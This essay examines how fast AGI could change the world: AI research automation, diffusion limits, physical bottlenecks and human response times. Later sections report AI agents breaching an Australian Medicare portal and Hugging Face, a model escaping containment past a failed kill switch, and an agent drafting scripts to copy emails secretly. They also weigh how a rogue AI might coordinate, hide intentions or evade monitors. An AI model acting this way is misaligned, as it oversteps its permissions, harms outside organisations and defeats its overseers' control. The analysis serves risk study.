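Most tests of AI research have a clear target, such as making a program run faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies' own reports show that models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such a problem. But the same models have low success rates on complicated debugging. Finding the cause of an unexpected failure is a large part of ordinary research, so this weakness probably slows the loop more than one would expect from the successes.

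Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results on one of the questions.

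Two questions are too few to support a general conclusion, and reviewers also reject a lot of research by people. The researchers who wrote the original papers may have been especially hard to satisfy, because they knew how they had answered the questions. But the outcome fits the reports from the companies. The agents could carry out the work but were weak at judging what would make a result convincing.

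Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on research depends on how many tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress. In engineering, AI seems to be quickly taking on more tasks and doing them better. If good judgement is the bottleneck, even free engineering labour might add little, though it would let researchers try out more of their ideas.

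### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past data, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort to produce the next doubling in efficiency, which is roughly 15 per cent more research effort for each point.

They then estimated how much each point has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is too little to sustain the loop. Reaching 15 per cent would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

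The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would amount to about 2 to 4 per cent per point. Engineers' work is also only one part of research, so making it four times as fast does not make research as a whole four times as fast.

However, the calculation averages over more than a year of rapid change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each point would have added 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate is good evidence that the loop had not sustained itself over the period as a whole, but weaker evidence about the most recent models.

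Tadepalli, in October 2026, asked a different question: if recent trends continued, would the loop eventually sustain itself? He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, two things have to improve fast enough:

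- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If it grows too slowly, people's remaining tasks hold everything up.
- **Efficiency** is how much work a chip gets done on the tasks AI can already do. If it grows too slowly, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and there are too few AI researchers to go round.

He estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Using the time people need for METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, though his range of inputs allows anything from 30 to 73 per cent. The calculation assumes that real research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, and that a model can do every task up to a certain length. Both assumptions are doubtful because models have trouble with judgement.

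For each condition, a value above 1 means that improvement is fast enough. His best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could stop the loop even if both conditions held.

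His more reliable result is that efficiency is more likely to be the weak point, since it was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of cases. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Measuring better how efficiently the best models can do a fixed task would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than further tests of what they can do.

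Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop could also accelerate narrowly, with AI improving quickly at optimising its own software, where a computer can check the results, but slowly at most other work. Progress might be limited even within AI research. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down until AI learned to improve the other step too.

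*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that letting people outside AI companies see how far the companies have automated AI research be made a priority. Outsiders can currently see very little. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any AI company spends running models for its own research, even though that spending is one of the main inputs to the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

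## Limits set by physical work, experiments and institutions

Even if AI systems keep improving their successors, someone still has to turn their capabilities into medicines, machines or other products, and other people have to start using those products. Many researchers who expect AI to become very capable think these later steps will take decades. If they are right, the slow-human model's assumption about slow channels could hold no matter how many copies run or how fast they think.

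### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slowness in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, but over several decades. They also distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change its surroundings). They expect capability to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop power from growing with it, because people decide what an AI may control.

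They also distinguish the invention of a method from its diffusion, meaning its spread into use by firms, governments and households. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
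| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

Safety concerns cause long delays in adopting software where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, for example whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, from the hospital software company Epic, was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing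 it was partly recognising patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

The spread of electricity shows how organisations cause delay. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electricity until they also rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. An AGI might have worked out the better layout quickly, but people would still have had to rebuild the factories.

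A job can also survive after machines master its best-known task. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, though nobody has identified an ability that explains why hospitals still need radiologists.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement would not change their conclusion much, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

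### Whether the boldest users set the pace

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a budget, technicians and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

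Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures count everyone who has tried AI and don't show how much they use it or for what. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but for many this meant transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

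A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is equivalent to AI making each of those hours 25 per cent more productive. These figures are two years old and use has grown since, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

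Hours of use are a poor measure of a technology's leverage, even though they are a good guide to its economic output. The AI Futures Project notes, for example, that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also mentions the American tariffs of April 2025, whose rates matched a formula that several chatbots suggested when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI. If an official had taken the formula from a chatbot, a single conversation would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours of AI use.

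The AI Futures Project's main argument concerns how AI companies, governments and armed forces use AI. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it, with little regulation to stop them. In a survey of American government employees, 51 per cent said they used AI daily or several times a week. The Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and follows different rules. This is a serious gap in the case that adoption will be slow, since an army at war may accept risks that a hospital would not.

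Writers outside the two groups disagree as well. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI treat it as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Both criticisms are fair, because effects that begin gradually can still become rapid, and anyone who forecasts that they will has to explain what happens to courts, ministries and firms along the way.

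### More code, but not much more software in use

Software should be the easiest industry for AI to speed up, because its product is entirely digital. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the output of each developer who began using an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

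The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes lines as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they become part of the project.

| What the developer produces | Output with AI compared with output without it |
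|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, while finished releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means the two are poor substitutes.

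A simple case shows how strict that limit is. If AI output X and human effort H matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

final output = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

with both inputs starting at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, final output rises by 24 per cent. If X becomes infinite, it rises by only 26 per cent. Developers could do better by moving time from writing code to reviewing it, and an AI that could review code reliably would change the equation itself.

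Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new applications had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies make for their own use, where AI might be having a larger effect.

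Other studies also find that the benefit depends on the setting. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. But in a randomised trial of early agents in 2025, experienced developers became 19 per cent less productive when using AI on projects they knew well. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and found a physically invalid calculation that had passed the numerical tests. Someone without training in physics might have released the software with that error.

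Firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. The share that reported using it in the US Census Bureau's business survey recently rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, with the question unchanged. It would reach 50 per cent in a little under five years if it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or in a little under three if it kept growing by the same proportion. That 50 per cent would still include firms that use AI for only one small task.

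These figures describe people using AI as a tool. They are strong evidence that a company can't multiply its finished output just by buying more AI labour for one stage. They are weaker evidence about an AGI that could do every stage itself, including the review, though people would still have to want what it made.

### Experiments and the need for trial and error

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he also thinks the physical world will hold AI back. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This AI is far more capable than an AGI would need to be, so any limit on it should also apply to an AGI.

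He borrows an idea from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He names five things it might lack or be unable to change:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and materials react at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
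- **Predictability.** Nobody can forecast a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **Permission.** Laws, habits and public fears can delay technology that works, as happened with nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many components.

Amodei argues that intelligence can find ways around many of these limits over time. It might replace a slow experiment on animals with a faster one on cells, or help to build a better measuring instrument. He therefore rejects the idea that superior intelligence would add very little, but he also rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days.

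Biology is his main example. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of that delay does not seem to have been caused by a missing experiment.

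How much a tenfold increase in the rate of major discoveries would speed up biology depends on the rest of the work. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress. If the other half continued at its old pace, independently of the discoveries, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast. If each advance needed both kinds of work in turn, and each kind currently took half the time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only about 1.8. Amodei thinks most other progress follows from the major discoveries, which would support the higher figure, but the need to run clinical trials after a discovery supports the lower one.

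Testing a vaccine can take much longer than designing it. Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Designing it instantly would have saved about two days out of 11 months. But earlier vaccines had usually taken years, so governments and companies can shorten the slow stages a great deal when they are determined to.

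An AGI would not need its own laboratory, since contract laboratories run experiments for paying clients. If a project needed 60 two-week experiments, one laboratory would take 120 weeks to run them one after another. Ten laboratories working in parallel could finish in 12 weeks, provided that the experiments don't depend on each other. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten laboratories are no faster than one, and the AGI can save time only by needing fewer experiments. The laboratories would also have queues, prices and rules about what they will do for clients they don't know.

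A participant in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks have no workaround. That is a reasonable warning against treating today's delays as permanent, but nobody can assume that every bottleneck has a workaround, and finding one may itself take experiments.

The dispute over self-driving cars is about the same question. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow progress to safety, because developers could expand their road tests only gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real problem is that AI needs too much data, and future systems may need less. A reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objects that learners often make the right movements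 without instruction, so people may start with useful skills rather than learn everything from a few examples.

Even a car that learned as quickly as a teenager would still have to prove itself. After n miles without a death, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about

3 / n deaths per mile.

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so showing that a car is at least that safe takes about 250 million miles without a death. A thousand cars each covering 100,000 miles a year would take two and a half years to drive that far. More cars, good simulations or evidence from minor accidents could shorten the test, but a more intelligent driver would not shorten it directly.

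### What fast thinking could do for a building project

An AGI might build a data centre to run more copies of itself. The table gives made-up but plausible durations for building a medium-sized one, first with an ordinary team and then with an AGI that plans almost instantly.

| Step | Ordinary team | With an AGI | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site and designing the building | 6 months | 2 weeks | Surveys of the ground |
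| Getting permits and a grid connection | 12 months | 9 months | Hearings, notice periods and official decisions |
| Constructing the building | 10 months | 8 months | Digging, pouring concrete and assembling steel |
| Installing power, cooling and computers | 6 months | 5 months | Manual work by electricians and fitters |
| Testing | 2 months | 6 weeks | Running the equipment under load |
| Total | 36 months | 24 months | |

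The AGI makes the design stage 12 times as fast, but the whole project only 1.5 times as fast. It saves some time in later stages by scheduling the work better, filling in forms correctly and noticing mistakes before anyone builds them, but it can't make concrete harden faster or require a council to meet early.

Slow deliveries can reduce the gain further. Suppose both teams order the large transformers as soon as the design is ready, and delivery takes 22 months. The ordinary team orders in month 6 and receives them in month 28, just as the building is finished. The AGI orders after two weeks and has a building ready after 17.5 months, but then waits five months for the transformers. Its project takes 29 months, so the wait cancels more than 40 per cent of the time it would have saved.

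A good planner would look for a project that needs less construction. Elon Musk's company xAI says it installed its first large cluster of chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines for power. Renting computers in somebody else's data centre can take minutes. So an AGI could often avoid construction while existing buildings and machines had spare capacity, but it would face the full construction delays once it needed more than already existed.

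### Robots and existing factories

Robots could eventually do the digging and wiring. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industry than in offices, especially if companies must build robots and refit factories. It thinks these barriers can be overcome, partly because AI could help with both the engineering and the bureaucracy.

How long it would take to build a large robot workforce depends heavily on current production. Factories worldwide install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, most of them arms fixed in one place. If yearly production started at that level and doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in the eighth year. If it doubled every two years, the total would pass 100 million in the thirteenth. That would still be only about 3 per cent of the number of human workers in the world.

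Existing factories could provide a faster start. Carmakers produce around 90 million vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity switched to robots and made one robot in place of each vehicle, production would begin at nine million a year. If production doubled each year, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in the fourth year. This assumes that suppliers could deliver enough motors, gears and sensors, and that the robots had good enough software to be useful.

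American carmakers' switch to weapons production in the Second World War shows how fast such a change can go. They stopped making civilian cars in early 1942. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed the first bomber in the autumn of 1942, and was finishing about one an hour by 1944. Even with government money, wartime urgency and one of the world's best manufacturers running it, the plant took three years to reach full speed. An AGI might avoid some of Ford's mistakes, but this history suggests that building a huge robot workforce would take years rather than weeks.

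### Actors that do not wait for adoption

Slow diffusion limits an AI that acts against people's wishes much less than one whose effects depend on people choosing to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for human attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that their forecast of slow effects on jobs rests on the speed of diffusion, but their view of misuse does not, because an attacker can cause harm without any organisation first adopting the technology. The risk from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

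The same reasoning applies to an AI that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Anyone who argues that slow diffusion would prevent an AGI from having rapid effects is therefore assuming that the AGI will wait for permission.

An institution's slowness can even help an attacker. A school that takes three years to approve new software may also be slow to fix its old software. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks because many of them have weak defences. They point out that AI helps defenders too, as did earlier programs that searched for software flaws far faster than people could. But these tools help an institution only once it adopts them, and attackers may already have them by then.

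Physical steps would slow and expose even an actor that ignores the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that anyone planning a biological attack would need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Suppliers can check orders, and authorities can track dangerous materials. An AI might deceive some of them or find human help, but each step would take time and give someone a chance to notice.

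### Disruption and lasting control

Breaking a system usually takes less time and material than building one. An operator can shut down a power station in seconds, even though it took years to build. An AGI that aimed only to disrupt systems could therefore avoid most of the delays in the data centre example, because those systems already exist.

Past cyberattacks show that disruption can happen quickly and fade soon afterward. In December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled much of the shipping company Maersk's computer network. Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The attackers caused enormous losses, but they never ran Ukraine's power grid or Maersk's ships.

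An attacker who wants to keep control of a system has to stop its owners from repairing it, and usually has to keep it working. A port is valuable because crane drivers, customs officers, lorry firms and banks all do their part, and most of them would stop if they thought an intruder was in charge. An attacker can use threats to profit from a system without running it, as ransomware gangs do when they disrupt businesses for money. An AI that could repeat an attack at will might force people to give it computers or leave it alone. But each threat gives the victims a reason to disconnect machines, replace software and look for whoever is responsible.

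An AI that wanted to survive would also have to avoid damaging what it depends on. Its chips need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the factories that make new chips depend on thousands of suppliers in many countries. The AI would need people to keep those systems running until robots could take over, which would take years even on the most optimistic of the robot figures above. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore this limit and still do terrible harm.

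## Whether people and other AI systems could respond in time

Physical and institutional delays would give people time to stop an AGI only if they noticed what it was doing. Victims who reacted to a month-long attack within a day would have most of the month left to stop it, but if they learned of it three months later, it would already be over. The slow-human model's last assumption, that people would react in time, therefore depends on both how quickly the AI acts and how quickly people respond.

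### Four stages of a response

Somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, which depends on good records and on alarms that people take seriously. Next, somebody has to work out whose AI is responsible. Victims see only what reaches their own machines, so they may need help from the company that runs it. Then someone with enough authority has to decide what to do, which is harder if the evidence is unclear or a shutdown would hurt customers. Finally, if the AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, while the victims have to fix the flaw it exploited, replace stolen credentials and check for other changes it made.

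These stages can overlap. For example, a company can disconnect a server before it knows who broke in, but the attacker may then move on to somebody else.

Delay matters most when a problem is growing. If it doubles every d days and the response takes T days, it will have grown by a factor of

2^(T/d).

A problem that doubled every week would grow less than threefold in ten days, but about 3,700-fold in 83 days. If most of the harm happens in the first few minutes, as it did with the Slammer worm, only defences that are already in place can help.

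Automatic monitoring can make detection much faster, but people have to check the false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent run in 10,000, a billion harmless runs would produce 100,000 false alarms. Checking them at half an hour each would take one person 25 working years. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one run in a million, the checking would take that person about three months.

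### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was using research questions to train and test an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One question was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Instead, an agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

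The access took place between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in California). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed at the time. OpenAI found the incident only after the attack on Hugging Face led it to review billions of earlier agent runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

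OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before that email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government had not yet received formal notice.

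The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff found the email after 35 and a half hours and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

The flaw was therefore confirmed 88 days after the access. Detection took up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI then waited another 29 before telling the agency. Services Australia, whose inbox had been criticised, accounted for only five. The flaw was still there at the end, so someone else could have found and used it during the month when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not.

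In its first notice, an email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later account lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early report may be incomplete even when the developer is cooperating. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

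Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A more harmful intrusion might have been easier to notice because something would have stopped working. But this case is strong evidence that an agent can enter a government system and leave without anyone reacting for weeks.

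### A faster response at Hugging Face

The response to the attack on Hugging Face was much quicker. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI discovered suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The table counts days from the first access in each case.

| Event | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 19 June | 11 July |
| Someone has noticed | By 12 August (day 54) | By 16 July (day 5) |
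| The public learns of it | 24 September (day 97) | 16 July (day 5) |
| OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | 24 September (day 97) | 21 July (day 10) |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, while in the Medicare case everyone depended on the developer to find and report the incident. The response to the Hugging Face attack was faster but still came too late to stop it, as the attack had wound down more than a week before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. The response did let the companies repair their systems and remove access that later agents might have used.

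Several other incidents came to light only long after they happened. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic found its models' three intrusions by reviewing 141,000 test runs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

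People may also not know which developer to ask for a shutdown, because it can be unclear whose agents are responsible. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute them to the company.

### Rules for reporting

Developers currently decide when to report many of these incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", which may explain why the Medicare incident was not among the six. Delaying publication can keep other attackers from learning about an unrepaired flaw, but the affected organisation needs to know immediately.

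On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make reporting compulsory and create a regulator that can impose large penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review sets no rule or start date. It recommends that officials consider time limits.

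Those limits might have to be short. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Such averages depend heavily on which flaws are counted. But if his figure is even roughly right, checking an inbox only once a day could use up all the time available for repair. A faster reporting rule would have saved at most 29 days in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could not report an incident before finding it.

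### Developers' pauses

Companies have shown that they can stop work when something goes wrong. OpenAI halted some development after the attack on Hugging Face. After its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, Anthropic then suspended some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

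OpenAI's second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The company says it contained the incident. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. A shutdown plan can therefore fail at its last stage even if people detect the problem and decide to act.

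OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. On 28 September, it also stopped the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

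OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September, before the announcement. OpenAI did not tell the public that training had resumed until 23 October, so for about three weeks outsiders could not tell that the pause was over.

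During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments so it could fix the weaknesses they found. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version, so its users still had the flaw.

In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

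On 30 November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic took the more cautious step of pausing the general release of new frontier models and postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved technical staff to safety and security work in the meantime. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, so investors' demands did not prevent the delay.

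Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If developing a new generation of models took four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by about 75 per cent. The 14-day wait would matter more if AI research became much faster, because it would limit development to at most 26 generations a year even if the research were instant.

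Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and each company could end its own. They are good evidence that a developer can act within days once it knows about a problem, but weaker evidence that anyone would respond in time to an AI that its developer does not suspect, or one that runs on somebody else's computers.

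### Whether rivals would stop a single AI

An AGI that escaped its developer's control would still face opposition from others. States have armies, police and control over power supplies. Cloud companies can close accounts, and other firms would have their own AGIs to find flaws and track intruders. Some defenders would be specialised programs that are better at one job than a general system. The balance-of-power argument is that this opposition would stop any one AI from prevailing.

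Suppose a rogue AI controlled 1 per cent of the computing power that runs AGIs. If all the others worked against it, they would have 99 times its computing power. If only a tenth of them resisted and the rest carried on with their ordinary work, those resisting would still have almost ten times as much as the rogue. To control half the total, it would need nearly half of the other AIs to join it.

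Computing power is only a rough measure of strength. An intruder can choose the weakest target, while defenders have many systems to protect and often need permission to inspect or change them. A state might also protect a dangerous AI to gain an advantage over its rivals, who would have little time to catch up in a fast takeoff. But a few well-placed rivals might be enough to counter the AI, even if the others didn't act promptly.

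Karnofsky replies that the AIs on every side might cooperate against people. A company's AI guards would be useless if they sided with the intruder. In that case, adding more AI defenders could make matters worse, because people would be giving more computers and responsibilities to AIs working against them.

This reply assumes that AIs would cooperate across companies and countries, which is a strong assumption. They might have similar aims because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and they might share an interest in escaping human control. However, an AI could gain by exposing a rival, and two AIs that both wanted power might not trust each other to share it. Simple specialised defenders, such as a program that only looks for unusual network traffic, are harder to recruit because they have no plans of their own, though an intruder might still deceive them.

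The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for the condition, because hundreds of agents helped each other without instructions from a person. But they all came from one company, and most ran on the same model. There is much less evidence on whether AIs from competing developers would join a risky plan against their owners. Until there is more, rival AIs look like a real but unreliable protection, which works better if they differ in design and training.

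### Whether warnings would be enough

A related argument is that people would see smaller failures before a catastrophic one and would have time to fix the cause. Events in 2026 support the claim that smaller failures would come first. After a series of incidents, companies paused training and Australia began work on a new law. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing emails but had never run them. Developers can learn from such a case before anyone is harmed.

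Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always stop the danger in time. He compares an AI uprising to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. AIs that wanted power might likewise behave well while they expected to lose. People would then mostly see failures by careless or badly informed AIs, and correcting those failures would not show whether the others were safe.

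This reply also depends on coordination. If each AI decided separately when to act, some would probably act too early and alert people to the rest. If the AIs could agree to wait for a good moment, a quiet period would be only weak evidence of safety. The 2026 incidents did not require such patience. Those agents were mostly trying to complete their tasks, and some left extensive records of what they were doing.

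### Harm without overcoming everyone

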